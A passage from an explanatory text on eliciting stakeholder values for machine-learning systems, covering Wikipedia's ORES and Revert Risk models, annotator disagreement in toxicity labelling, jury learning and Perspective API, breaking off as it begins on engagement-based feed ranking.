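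Most of the interviews are semi-structured, so the interviewer has a list of questions but can follow up on whatever the participant brings up. The interviewer typically asks whether it is "all right or not all right" for a technology to have some feature, and then why. To explore a tension, the interviewer can describe two people who want different things for different reasons and ask which one the participant resembles more. Interviewers can also vary one detail at a time. In a study of public records, researchers asked how comfortable people would be if others could search the records by state, then by city, neighbourhood, home address and name. The same technique would suit a moderation threshold. An interviewer could ask whether it is acceptable for a given number of every hundred edits a bot reverts to be good ones, and raise the number until the participant objects.

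Researchers then code the answers, which means sorting passages of the transcripts into categories. A coding manual gives each category a name, a definition and usually up to three sample answers. The manual for the study of cameras in a plaza ran to 36 pages. One sample answer, listed under privacy, accepts the cameras as long as they don't capture individual people. Another accepts them because the university owns the plaza, and is listed under property. Both people would have said yes in a yes-or-no survey, but they would disagree if the camera zoomed in on someone. Coding can reveal such disagreements, but it depends on the researcher's judgement about which reason belongs to which value.

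### Scenarios, matrices and provotypes

Interviews work less well when nobody has used the technology yet. Value scenarios are short stories about its future use, written to draw attention to indirect stakeholders, widespread adoption and effects that take years to appear. Researchers often write them, but participants can too. In one project, homeless young people wrote stories about mobile phones and safety, and a later design workshop used the stories as prompts.

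An ethical matrix is a table with stakeholders in the rows and values in the columns. Each cell holds what that value requires for that group. Ben Mepham devised it for questions in bioethics, and Muhlenbach (2020), in *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems*, applies it to a music service for independent artists. Part of that matrix looks like this:

| | Equity | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
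| Listeners | An equal chance to discover interesting music | Recommendations that suit their tastes | Varied music at a low price |
| Artists | An equal chance of being recommended, however popular they are | Confidence that recommendations are fair | Enough pay to live on |
| Independent labels | The same chance of success for every artist | All their artists appear in recommendations | New listeners for the label |

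The "usefulness" column shows a conflict over money, since listeners want low prices and artists want to earn a living. Listeners who want music that suits them also conflict with unknown artists who want an equal chance. Muhlenbach's team responded to this second conflict by measuring how different two pieces of music seem and recommending music that is moderately different from what the listener knows. A fan of trip hop might hear dub or acid house, but not classical music. If listeners dislike the suggestions, the system moves back towards what they already know. Muhlenbach presents this as respecting all the values, but the adjustment puts listeners' tastes ahead of artists' equal chance whenever the two clash. Muhlenbach also recommends workshops in which stakeholders meet and discuss their different opinions. A designer could fill in every cell of the matrix alone, but it would then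 contain only the designer's guesses.

Provotypes are prototypes made to provoke disagreement. Utterberg Modén, Leino Lindell and colleagues (2024), in *The Challenge of Incorporating End-User Values into Design*, used them with 40 people from Swedish secondary schools, divided equally among teachers, principals, students and staff who help schools develop their teaching. Participants first noted what they did to make their schools fair and drew storyboards of how AI might help with their work. In the recordings, the researchers found tensions between personalised teaching and learning together, between quick automated monitoring and what a teacher learns by talking to a student, and between useful data and students' privacy. The researchers drew paper interfaces that embodied these tensions, and participants criticised and redesigned them.

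Many participants were willing to let AI monitor students' progress, even to a degree "bordering on surveillance", so that nobody would fall behind. Utterberg Modén and colleagues suggest that these participants may have valued good education for all above students' privacy. That may be true of the adults, but the final focus groups, which discussed the values behind the designs, consisted of teachers, principals and development staff. Students, whose data the AI would use, had contributed prototypes but were not in those groups.

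### Value dams and flows

These methods usually produce more demands than one design can meet. Jessica Miller and colleagues introduced a way to narrow the options in 2007, while designing a system for sharing knowledge and code inside a large software company. Designers first discard any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose (a value dam), then favour those that many people find appealing (value flows). The team used the method to balance privacy, anonymity and reputation. They applied it to management policy as well as software because anonymous posting, for instance, interacts with whether contributions count in an employee's annual review.

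Suppose 100 Wikipedia editors consider two ways to handle suspicious edits. Sixty like the idea of a bot that reverts the edits without notice, but 12 strongly object. Fifty like a filter that highlights the edits for review, and 3 strongly object. The bot would win a popularity vote, but a 10% limit on strong objections would rule it out and allow the filter.

Friedman and colleagues report that projects have used cut-offs of around 7 to 10%, and call the right figure an open question. The choice hardly matters in small samples. Among 16 interviewees, one strong objection is 6% and two are 12.5%, so any two people can block an option. In a large sample where newcomers make up 2% of the people surveyed, all of them could object without creating a dam. Northeastern University recommends that designers sometimes put a minority's values first when the effects on it are severe, which requires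 looking at who objects and what they stand to lose.

The method also works better for optional features than for thresholds. Designers can leave out a bot, but a system that acts on scores needs a threshold, and every possible setting may have strong opponents.

### The ORES interviews

ORES went online in July 2015. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that reviewing about 290,000 edits across all language editions would take 483 hours of labour a day without ORES's damage model, and that the model can cut this by 90%. Besides saving labour, ORES was meant to address a problem with earlier automated tools, which had reverted newcomers' first edits so brusquely that many left, despite a Wikipedia policy against "biting" them. It therefore scored edits for good faith as well as damage, using examples that editors had labelled. According to MIT Technology Review's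 *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015), one hope was that a tool could prompt reviewers to be careful with a well-meaning editor and send that editor a message.

Most editors never see ORES itself. Volunteers and staff at the Wikimedia Foundation build tools on top of its scores, and editors use those. Smith and colleagues interviewed 16 people by phone or video: four Foundation staff, an intern who had helped implement ORES, two outside researchers, two volunteer developers and seven editors. They asked about each person's role, experience with ORES and ideas for its future, then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. They kept recruiting in each group until further interviews stopped adding anything new. Five values emerged across the groups:

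- ORES should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, whose content keeps growing while its number of active editors does not.
- Human judgement should have the final say. One developer would accept a very accurate bot only if somebody had a stop button.
- Tools should support different ways of working. Huggle, a tool for reviewing edits quickly, had no button for fixing an edit, so people often reverted edits that were almost good.
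- The system should encourage positive engagement with diverse editors. A newcomer wanted the algorithm to explain what was wrong with an edit and how to do it better.
- People and algorithms should both earn trust. Some participants wanted help assessing editors' records, though a Foundation director warned that the community would dislike a trust score for every editor.

Smith and colleagues saw no obvious conflict between the groups over these values. When they posted a draft on one of Wikipedia's discussion pages, editors there agreed with all five.

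This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Everyone interviewed was still involved with Wikipedia or studying it. The least experienced editor had made about 300 edits, and Smith and colleagues say that newcomers were especially hard to recruit. People who left after a bot reverted their first edit would have been even harder to find, and they are the most likely to disagree with the reviewers. The values are also so broad that a reviewer and a newcomer can both endorse saving labour and welcoming new editors but choose very different thresholds.

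### Three tensions

The interviews revealed tensions among the shared values, including one over which information the model may use. Aaron Halfaker, who built most of ORES, let its edit-quality model use changes to an article but not other people's reactions to an editor, such as past warnings. He knew that warnings would improve the predictions, and leaving them out would have appeared only as a loss in both precision and recall. He said he was "almost doubling the amount of work" for reviewers because he did not want the model to use "rap sheets". He still thought the decision was right, though it bothered him.

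The choice still left inexperienced editors at some disadvantage. ORES also used editors' registration status and experience as inputs. Most low-quality edits come from new and unregistered users, so a model with this information may learn to score all edits from these users as more likely to be low quality.

Another tension concerns speed. Wikipedia's tools can remove a bad edit within seconds or minutes, which protects readers but can discourage a well-meaning editor. A volunteer developer suggested reverting well-meaning mistakes later, since the worst result might be a syntax error that stays visible for an hour or a day. The newcomer with 300 edits complained that new article drafts could wait months for a review. Both wanted Wikipedia to be kinder to new contributors, but the developer wanted slower reversion and the newcomer wanted faster reviews.

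The third case is Patrobot, a bot that a developer built for Spanish Wikipedia using ORES. It instantly reverted any edit that ORES scored as more likely than not to be vandalism. At that setting the model's precision was 25%, so three out of four reversions were wrong. The bot ran for weeks, and the community could not turn it off. Halfaker had wanted ORES to encourage experiments, and Patrobot was one, but he said that anyone who can use ORES can also use it inappropriately.

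This failure was partly a factual mistake. If the scores had matched real frequencies, at least half of the reverted edits would have been vandalism. A standard precision figure already showed the problem, so Patrobot does not meet the conditions given earlier for a hidden value conflict. It did expose a dispute over how freely outsiders should be able to deploy a model that can undo other people's work.

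Halfaker also co-authored the study. He helped to frame it, recruit participants and write the paper, but did not analyse the interviews or write the results. His co-authors are confident that the findings would have been similar without his interview. That is plausible for the five values. But two of the study's most specific tensions, those involving Patrobot and the ignored warnings, were reported by him, the designer who already knew about them, rather than by the editors they affected.

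### From a value to a model requirement

A developer cannot directly train a model to "encourage positive engagement". *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) describes a values hierarchy for translating such goals into technical requirements. People first interpret a value as norms, the properties a system should have, and then turn each norm into a requirement that somebody can build. For example, privacy might become informed consent, which might become an opt-in box. Neither step is a logical deduction, so someone can accept the value but dispute the requirement, and writing the steps down shows where the disagreement begins.

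The interviews suggest that human authority imposes different requirements on different tools. Editors preferred ORES to emphasise recall when people would check the flagged edits. A harmless edit flagged for review takes a little of the reviewer's time, whereas a bot's mistake undoes somebody's work, so by the threshold rule a bot needs a higher threshold. Halfaker advised setting the precision first and then getting as much recall as possible, which Patrobot's developer had not done.

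Wikipedia's review filters use requirements of this kind. Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's developers track their work, records the settings that Finnish Wikipedia used with ORES's good-faith model:

| Filter | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Likely good | Find as many good-faith edits as possible with at least 99.5% precision |
| Maybe bad | Let reviewers skip as many edits as possible while still catching at least 90% of bad-faith edits |
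| Likely bad | Find as many bad-faith edits as possible with at least 60% precision |
| Very likely bad | Find as many bad-faith edits as possible with at least 90% precision |

ORES then works out the score that meets each requirement. People can more easily discuss whether four wrong flags in ten are acceptable than whether a score of 0.43 is.

The decision about warnings restricts the model's inputs, even if this lowers its precision and recall. The tension over speed leads to a requirement outside the model. For example, a tool could wait before reverting an edit that scores high for both damage and good faith, unless the damage is serious.

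To protect newcomers, developers could limit the errors made against them. Smith and colleagues suggest letting communities request models in such terms, and give an example that asks for the fewest false negatives for newcomers while keeping overall error below 0.1. This looks like a slip. They define a false positive elsewhere as a good edit that the model predicts to be damaging, and that is the error that hurts newcomers. The request would then be:

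Minimise FPR(newcomers), subject to overall error < 0.1

Here FPR is the share of newcomers' good edits that the model flags. This version still has a problem, which a hypothetical set of 10,000 edits illustrates. Of these edits, 300 are damaging. Newcomers made 1,000 of the edits, including 800 good ones. Each model below, except the one that flags nothing, also wrongly flags 90 good edits by experienced editors.

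| Model | Newcomers' good edits flagged | Damaging edits missed | Overall error | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 300 | 3.0% | 0% |
| No cap | 80 (10%) | 60 | 2.3% | 80% |
| Newcomer FPR capped at 2% | 16 (2%) | 140 | 2.5% | 53% |

A model that flags nothing satisfies the request, with an overall error of 3%, so a usable requirement would also need to set a minimum recall. With the cap, the model flags 64 fewer edits by well-meaning newcomers but misses 80 additional damaging edits, while overall error barely changes. Reviewers and newcomers who agreed on all five values could easily disagree about whether to accept that tradeoff.

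Smith and colleagues made 25 recommendations. They did not train a model with such a cap or test whether their findings changed ORES. The study therefore shows that interviews can suggest requirements, but not that anyone adopted them or that newcomers benefited.

### Letting editors examine the model

Smith and colleagues also proposed showing communities how a model trades one value against another. ORES Explorer, an interactive visualisation from 2021, did this for people building tools with ORES. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) lets editors choose a set of edits, look at their damage scores and decide whether ORES was right.

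Checking whether ORES was right requires agreement on what "damaging" means. ORES had learned from labels collected on Wikilabels, a separate website where only one volunteer labeled each edit, so disagreements were not visible. After interviewing eight Wikipedians, Kuo and colleagues built Wikibench, which lets editors label edits as they review them on Wikipedia. Each person gives an individual label and can mark it as uncertain. The edit also has a shared "primary" label, which starts as the first person's answer. Anyone can change it, and people who disagree can discuss it. Wikibench does not take a majority vote because, on Wikipedia, polling is not a substitute for discussion.

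Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. Early on, two of them gave opposite labels to an edit that added links to an article already full of them. One participant argued that too many links damage legibility, while another agreed that there were too many but didn't think this damaged the article. The discussion moved on to what "damaging" means in general, and the group rewrote the definition, which in effect changed the target variable. Under the new definition, an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse is not damaging.

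Some disagreements were factual. One editor saw no harm in adding a picture of a coffee product until a colleague from Singapore pointed out that it contained a company logo and broke copyright. Other disagreements remained after discussion, such as one over an edit that split a link in two, where some editors cited the style guide and others said the text now read better. Kuo and colleagues use the confidence ratings to help separate such cases. If people disagree but are unsure, the edit may be ambiguous, whereas confident disagreement is more likely to reflect a real difference in perspective.

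To check the labels, Kuo and colleagues asked five other Wikipedians to relabel, through ordinary discussion, 33 edits on which Wikilabels and Wikibench differed. Their conclusions matched Wikibench's labels more often than Wikilabels'. But the test was small, and the five came from people interested in joining the original study. Open discussion also has a risk, which one participant described as the "big guys" going one way and the "small guys" following.

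### What replaced ORES

Lift Wing, a newer system for running Wikimedia's models, has replaced ORES. In 2023, Wikimedia asked ORES users to move to Lift Wing within five months and said that all of ORES's models were available there. Wikimedia also had new models called Revert Risk, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop* offers as more precise alternatives to the damage and good-faith models. The ORES name was still in use in February 2026, when a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator said that the "ORES/LiftWing infrastructure" had stopped working for filtering recent changes.

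The move from ORES's damage model to Revert Risk changes the target variable from editors' judgements about damage to whether someone reverted an edit. Records of reversions are plentiful and nobody has to label them, but people revert edits for many reasons. Kuo and colleagues describe a case in which a vandal kept undoing an edit that removed vandalism. Revert Risk correctly predicted that someone would revert the edit, but a patroller who took the score as a sign of damage would have blamed the wrong person.

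According to its documentation, Revert Risk beats ORES in almost all scenarios at predicting reversions, but Kuo and colleagues found that ORES did better on the Wikibench labels. ORES had an AUC of 0.84 and Revert Risk 0.79, where AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen damaging edit higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. As with the hospital models that predicted cost or illness, each model did better at the task its developers had trained it for. The result is preliminary because it rests on twelve people's judgements, and the editors warned that their edits were not a representative sample. Wikimedia's staff have also said that volunteers who moved their tools to Revert Risk were happy with it and that nobody had asked to switch back. That feedback is useful, but it comes from people who run the tools and reveals little about the people whose edits the tools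 revert.

Communities have gained more control over thresholds, though not everywhere. In 2017 developers changed the thresholds for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. A user complained on Wikimedia Phabricator (2017) that edits by trusted users had turned half of their watchlist red, which marked them as "very likely damaging". Reviewers can choose which filter to apply, but developers have set the scores that the filters use in Wikimedia's configuration files.

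According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Automoderator, a newer tool, automatically reverts edits whose Revert Risk score exceeds a threshold that each community can configure. Local administrators can turn it off immediately, which Spanish editors could not do with Patrobot. A dashboard shows its estimated false positive rate. The options planned on Phabricator included a mode that only logs what the tool would have done and a limit on how often it may revert the same editor on a page.

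Turkish Wikipedia has used a threshold of about 0.985. If the scores are accurate probabilities, this threshold implies that a wrongful reversion is roughly 66 times as bad as a missed one. Turkish editors can change the threshold, but Wikimedia's researchers decided for every community that the score would predict reversion. On Wikimedia Phabricator, a contributor objected to applying the general model to Wikidata, whose own damage and good-faith models were "quite different" from those of other wikis, and asked whether there was a replacement.

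## Disagreement among labellers: comment moderation

Wikipedia's editors could discuss a disputed label before deciding on it. The annotators who label comments for moderation filters usually don't ever meet, so developers use a formula, most often a majority vote, to combine their answers.

### How a majority vote removes a dispute

Majority voting works well when a question has one right answer and people make independent mistakes. If each annotator has an 80% chance of spotting a cat in a photograph, a majority of five annotators will be right about 94% of the time. When annotators judge whether a comment is abusive, those in the minority may not have made a mistake. Suppose a comment mocks a religious practice, and two of its ten annotators belong to that religion. If those two always find such comments abusive and the other eight never do, the two will be outvoted every time. Labelling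 more comments or hiring more annotators in the same proportions won't change that.

Developers then use the winning label both to train the filter and to test it. In this invented example, ten annotators judge each of three comments.

| Comment | Annotators who call it abusive | Majority label | Annotators who agree with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Abusive | 10 |
| B | 6 | Abusive | 6 |
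| C | 3 | Not abusive | 7 |

A filter that reproduces all three labels has an accuracy of 100%, although it contradicts 7 of the 30 individual judgements. No filter could contradict fewer. Whether it removes comment B or leaves it up, at least four annotators will disagree.

### Measuring accuracy person by person

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much disagreement among labellers matters in practice, using 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had released for a public competition, each rated by four to ten annotators.

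The competition scored models by ROC AUC, the measure used earlier to compare ORES with Revert Risk. Here it is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. It equals the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Nobody has to choose a threshold to calculate it, but someone must first decide which comments are toxic.

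The best published model scored 0.95 against the majority labels. Gordon and colleagues then considered an imaginary filter that always matches the majority. Its AUC was 1 against the majority labels but 0.73 against each annotator's own view. The paper's headline comparison of 0.95 with 0.73 therefore compares a real model with this imaginary filter. Gordon and colleagues also tested a real model built on a popular design from the competition. On the same test, its score fell from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall from 0.83 to 0.50, while its precision hardly changed.

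They describe the imaginary filter's scores as the best that any classifier could achieve. For AUC, this is true only if the filter must answer yes or no. In the table above, a filter that gives the majority verdicts has an AUC of 0.74 against the 30 individual judgements. A filter that scores the comments 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the share of annotators who object to each, gets 0.83 because it ranks the comment scored 0.6 between the other two. A moderator could use that ranking to find comments that need a closer look, but a system that removes comments automatically still has to decide between the annotators who object to a comment and those who don't.

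The same adjustment made much less difference to tasks with less room for opinion. A filter that matched the majority still agreed with 91% of individual judgements about what a photograph showed and 99.7% of those about which sense of a word a sentence used. It agreed with 63% of individual judgements about the credibility of news articles.

### Carelessness and unclear instructions

Some annotators click without reading, so part of the disagreement is surely noise. Gordon and colleagues allowed for this before arriving at 0.73. Jigsaw's data contained about 100,000 repeat labels, where an annotator had rated the same comment again. Let p be the probability that an annotator gives an answer other than their usual one. Two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-disagreement is:

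r = 2p(1 − p)

For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, r was 0.291, which makes p about 0.18. Now let q be the share of annotators who called a comment toxic and q* the share who would usually call it toxic. Slips in both directions mix the two camps:

q = q*(1 − p) + (1 − q*)p

Solving for q* gives:

q* = (q − p) ÷ (1 − 2p)

If six in ten annotators called a comment toxic, removing the slips raises that share to about 0.65 (q*), and the comment remains disputed. Over the whole data set, the imaginary filter's AUC would have been 0.70 without the correction, so carelessness, as measured, accounts for only a small part of the fall from 1.

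The correction is imperfect. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, enough to show their usual answer. The correction moved the AUC only about a third of the way to the value calculated from those usual answers. The true limit could therefore differ somewhat from 0.73.

Repeat labels also can't detect unclear instructions, because someone who misreads the question will probably misread it the same way again. Developers who change one word in the instructions may change the target variable. In a pilot survey for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked what people look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". People mentioned profanity less often for "hateful" than for the other two words, and threats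 most often for "toxic".

Better definitions have had limited success, however. Gordon and colleagues cite a hate speech study in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve their agreement. They also cite a study in which moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts, although they presumably knew the forum's rules. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls it "a gross oversimplification" to minimise disagreement and fix the data sets.

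Removing careless annotators requires judgement too. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans rate the safety of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. They discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Finishing that fast is good evidence of inattention, but a rater who gave every conversation the same label could also have read them all and found nothing wrong.

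The remaining 104 raters still disagreed a great deal. Their majority verdict differed from a safety expert's label in 34% of conversations, most of which the expert called unsafe and the majority called safe. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from errors and poor task design. Developers who train language models on people's preferences face the same difficulty.

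### Who disagrees, and why

Annotators' beliefs would not predict their answers if disagreement were only noise. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Annotators with Attitudes* by asking 641 people to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and then answer questions about themselves and their views. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English without being abusive, and five contained swearing that did not refer to anyone's identity.

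Attitudes made the largest difference to ratings of the anti-Black posts. The table gives correlations with people's ratings of how racist those posts were. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Annotator's attitude or politics | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Scores high on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
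| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.44 |

Two of these attitudes, protecting people from harm and supporting free speech, are values. The question was only whether the post was racist, and someone who puts free speech first may still recognise a racist post. The correlation therefore suggests that people's views about what should be allowed are related to what they perceive, or at least to what they report.

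Race predicted the ratings less well. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. For the posts in African American English, the difference was not statistically significant. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, more conservative annotators gave higher racism ratings to posts containing a reclaimed slur.

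Kumar and colleagues paid 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each, from a pool of 107,620 comments posted on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. That share would be higher in ordinary discussion, because the researchers had picked many comments that people were likely to disagree about.

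They then estimated how each characteristic changed the odds that a person would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the others constant. Identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds by 1.64, which would raise a 30% probability to about 41%. Considering religion very important multiplied them by 1.84, being a parent by 1.33, and having been a target of toxic content by 1.48. People who had only witnessed such content were less likely than others to flag a comment, perhaps because they had become used to it. Men and women did not differ significantly.

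These odds measure how readily people flag comments, not whether they flag the same ones. Religious and LGBTQ+ participants both flagged more than average, but a forum that lowered its threshold for removing comments to satisfy one group might still leave up the comments that most trouble the other.

The survey also separated judging a comment from deciding what to do about it. About 30% of participants would never remove a comment from a platform, and a tenth of those had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". Participants who oppose all removal might agree completely with another participant's label, but a filter that removes every comment labelled "toxic" would still go against their views.

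### Jury learning

Some researchers now keep each annotator's answer instead of combining the answers at the start. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reviews evidence that this can improve models' performance, bring out minority views and expose ambiguous tasks. In 2025 the third Learning With Disagreements competition asked teams to predict both the spread of answers to an item and each annotator's answer. Its four tasks included detecting irony and sarcasm, but not abuse detection.

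Developers who can predict disagreement must still decide how a filter should handle it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a way to decide explicitly whose judgements the filter should follow. Their model, trained on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected, predicts how each annotator in that data set would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what each subscriber will enjoy. Separate parts of the model represent the comment's text, the individual annotator and the groups that person belongs to.

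The verdict on a comment takes four steps:

1. The developer allots seats on a jury, usually twelve, by characteristics recorded in the data, such as "conservative" or "Black woman".
2. The system randomly draws real annotators who fit those seats.
3. The model predicts each juror's rating, and the system averages the ratings into that jury's verdict.
4. The system repeats the draw many times, 100 in the study, and takes the median of the juries' averages.

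Taking the median prevents a few unusual juries from deciding the outcome. The developer can also see how many of the juries would have decided differently, and can inspect a single jury to see each juror's predicted rating, background and past labels. The mix of jurors can vary by topic, so a comment about women's rights could go to a jury with more women.

An invented example with simple yes-or-no votes shows how much the seats can matter. Members of a group that a comment targets each have a probability of 0.8 of calling it toxic, and everyone else has a probability of 0.3. The filter removes the comment if the jury's average is above 0.5. With two targeted members among twelve jurors, the average is:

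(2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3) ÷ 12 = 0.38

| Seats for the targeted group | Other seats | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.38 | Leave up |
| 4 | 8 | 0.47 | Leave up |
| 5 | 7 | 0.51 | Remove |
| 6 | 6 | 0.55 | Remove |

Nobody's opinion differs between the rows. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change of jury that would reverse a verdict. If n is the current number of seats for each group and n* the new number, the tool minimises:

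Σ (n − n*)²

The verdict must flip without changing the total number of seats. If the jury starts with two targeted jurors, this requires moving three seats, which gives 3² + 3² = 18. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.7 instead, both groups would want the comment removed, so no allocation would keep it up.

This tool directly tests whether the system's output depends on whose priorities come first, which is one of the conditions for a hidden value conflict. It can't establish which values are at stake, because the jurors' ratings come without reasons. To learn that, a developer would still have to ask people, or measure their attitudes as Sap and colleagues did.

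### The moderators' juries

The method depends on predicting individuals reasonably well. On the survey's scale of 0 to 4, the jury model's predictions differed from each annotator's rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. Among the racial groups reported, the standard model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12. The jury model reduced this to 0.65.

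Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design a twelve-person jury for an imaginary social media site. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had misunderstood the "Other" option. The proportion of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times that among the annotators behind the standard model, and the proportion of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The second ratio is so large partly because only about 1% of the annotators were non-binary.

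The jury model's average error for the people moderators wanted on their juries was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard model. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's on about 14% of comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time on those comments and 37% of the time on the rest.

The 14% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a different jury. The researchers changed both the model and the mix of people, so some verdicts may have changed because the new model predicts ratings better. They could have separated the two effects by comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the original annotators, using the same model for both.

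The form may also have influenced the juries. It offered seven options for race, only one of which was "White", so a moderator who spread the seats evenly would have produced a mostly non-White jury without thinking about who was at risk. However, ten moderators said they gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted, and thirteen mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness.

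### Differences within groups

Allotting seats by race or gender can be criticised for treating each group as having one opinion. To address this, Gordon and colleagues built a model that predicts individuals' judgements and an interface that shows where each juror stands within the group. But the developer still fills most seats by group, and the final median hides the variation within each one. In the example above, a jury with six targeted members would include, on average, about one who does not find the comment toxic.

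Their own results support the objection. When they let the model use annotators' groups but not their identities, its average error was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard model and 0.61 when it used both. Group membership alone therefore provided less than a third of the improvement.

Kumar and colleagues found something similar when they adjusted Perspective API's threshold to match what people wanted to see. Giving each person their own threshold raised accuracy by 86% on average. Separate thresholds for age groups raised it by about 21%, those for political groups did not raise it, and those for racial groups lowered it slightly. The gain from personal thresholds is probably inflated, since the researchers seem to have fitted and tested each one on the same 20 or so ratings. Even so, thresholds based on demographic groups look like a poor substitute for thresholds based on each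 person's own ratings.

Demographic seats are easier to defend as a way of giving a say to the people a decision affects. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Black jurors disagree with one another. The moderators' most common reason for giving a group more or less say was its experience of the issue. If experience is what matters, developers could allot seats by it directly, for instance to people who have been targets of online abuse. These people made up 29% of participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. Allotting seats this way would require asking annotators about painful experiences and storing the answers, and Gordon and colleagues warn that jurors' private details could leak.

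Another option is to have several moderators review a comment together when a model predicts disagreement about it, as in the panel review system for community moderators described in *Venire* (2024). On the ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, the system's model distinguished high-agreement comments from low-agreement ones with 73% accuracy. Accuracy was still 70% without information about who the raters were, so a forum may be able to find many of its disputed comments without collecting its members' demographic details.

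### Whose judgements Perspective API reproduced

Most websites don't train their own filter, so they adopt the judgements of somebody else's annotators. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw did not document the demographics of Perspective API's annotators or the labelling procedure. Researchers could therefore measure the service's biases but not trace them to their source.

Sap and colleagues tried to infer whose views Perspective API's scores reproduced. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they call this part of their work a pilot study. The result justifies further investigation but does not settle the question.

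The scores also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A forum that had chosen a threshold of 0.7 could have ended up enforcing a different standard without anyone there deciding to change it.

As of early December 2026, Perspective API is in its last weeks. According to its closure notice, it stopped accepting new requests for access after February, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure. Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to allow further study, and they want the developers of any successor to state for whom its definition of toxicity holds. Websites that now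 have to choose another filter can ask the same question before they adopt it.

### Who chooses the jury

Jury learning predicts the votes of people who each received a dollar for answering an online survey. They never see the new comments and can't argue with the other jurors, change their minds or refuse to serve. The developer chooses the jury and can deliberately leave out a relevant group. Jury learning makes that choice visible, which is better than leaving the majority to chance, but it gives the people affected no influence over the system.

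Community members would gain some control over moderation if they chose the jury themselves. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news-sharing site whose founder invites members to try different juries and agree on one. They also suggest that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let anyone test alternatives. The study did not try these proposals with a real community. The researchers also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

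The Uli dataset, published in 2023, contains posts in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, labelled by women and LGBTQIA people from South Asia who are affected by gendered abuse and have expertise on it. Annotators judged separately whether a post would be gendered abuse if directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality, and whether it would be if directed at anyone else. This changes the target variable, because the same words can receive two different labels. A filter that scores text without knowing whom it is directed at cannot reproduce that difference. Choosing annotators who are most exposed to abuse also favours one side of the dispute over thresholds, since people who fear that a filter will wrongly remove their posts may want different annotators.

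PolicyCraft, a system from Kuo and others who had worked on Wikibench, lets a community write its own policies. Members propose policies, test them against concrete cases, and discuss and vote on those cases to find where a policy needs revising. In a trial in two university courses, students who used it to write course policies reached more agreement and produced policies with more support than students using a version that did not guide them through cases.

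A forum could use the same process to decide whether its rule against insults covers reclaimed words. Its members would have to give reasons, which annotators' votes don't record, and they could change the rule instead of being repeatedly outvoted on individual comments. But course policies are a fairly easy test of the process. The students knew one another's situation and would all be subject to the result, whereas a comment filter also affects people who have left the forum because of the abuse and will not vote.

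## Asking users about the feed: recommendation systems

A comment filter decides whether each comment stays up, but the recommendation system behind a social media feed has to rank posts because no one can read them all. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people write around 400 million posts a day on Twitter, now called X, while each user reads only a few hundred. The company wants to keep users entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that goal is too vague to rank posts by. Most platforms therefore predict engagement, which includes likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent.

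### How engagement scoring works

For each post, a model estimates the probability that a particular user will take each of several actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose a system predicts only likes and replies, and has two posts to rank.

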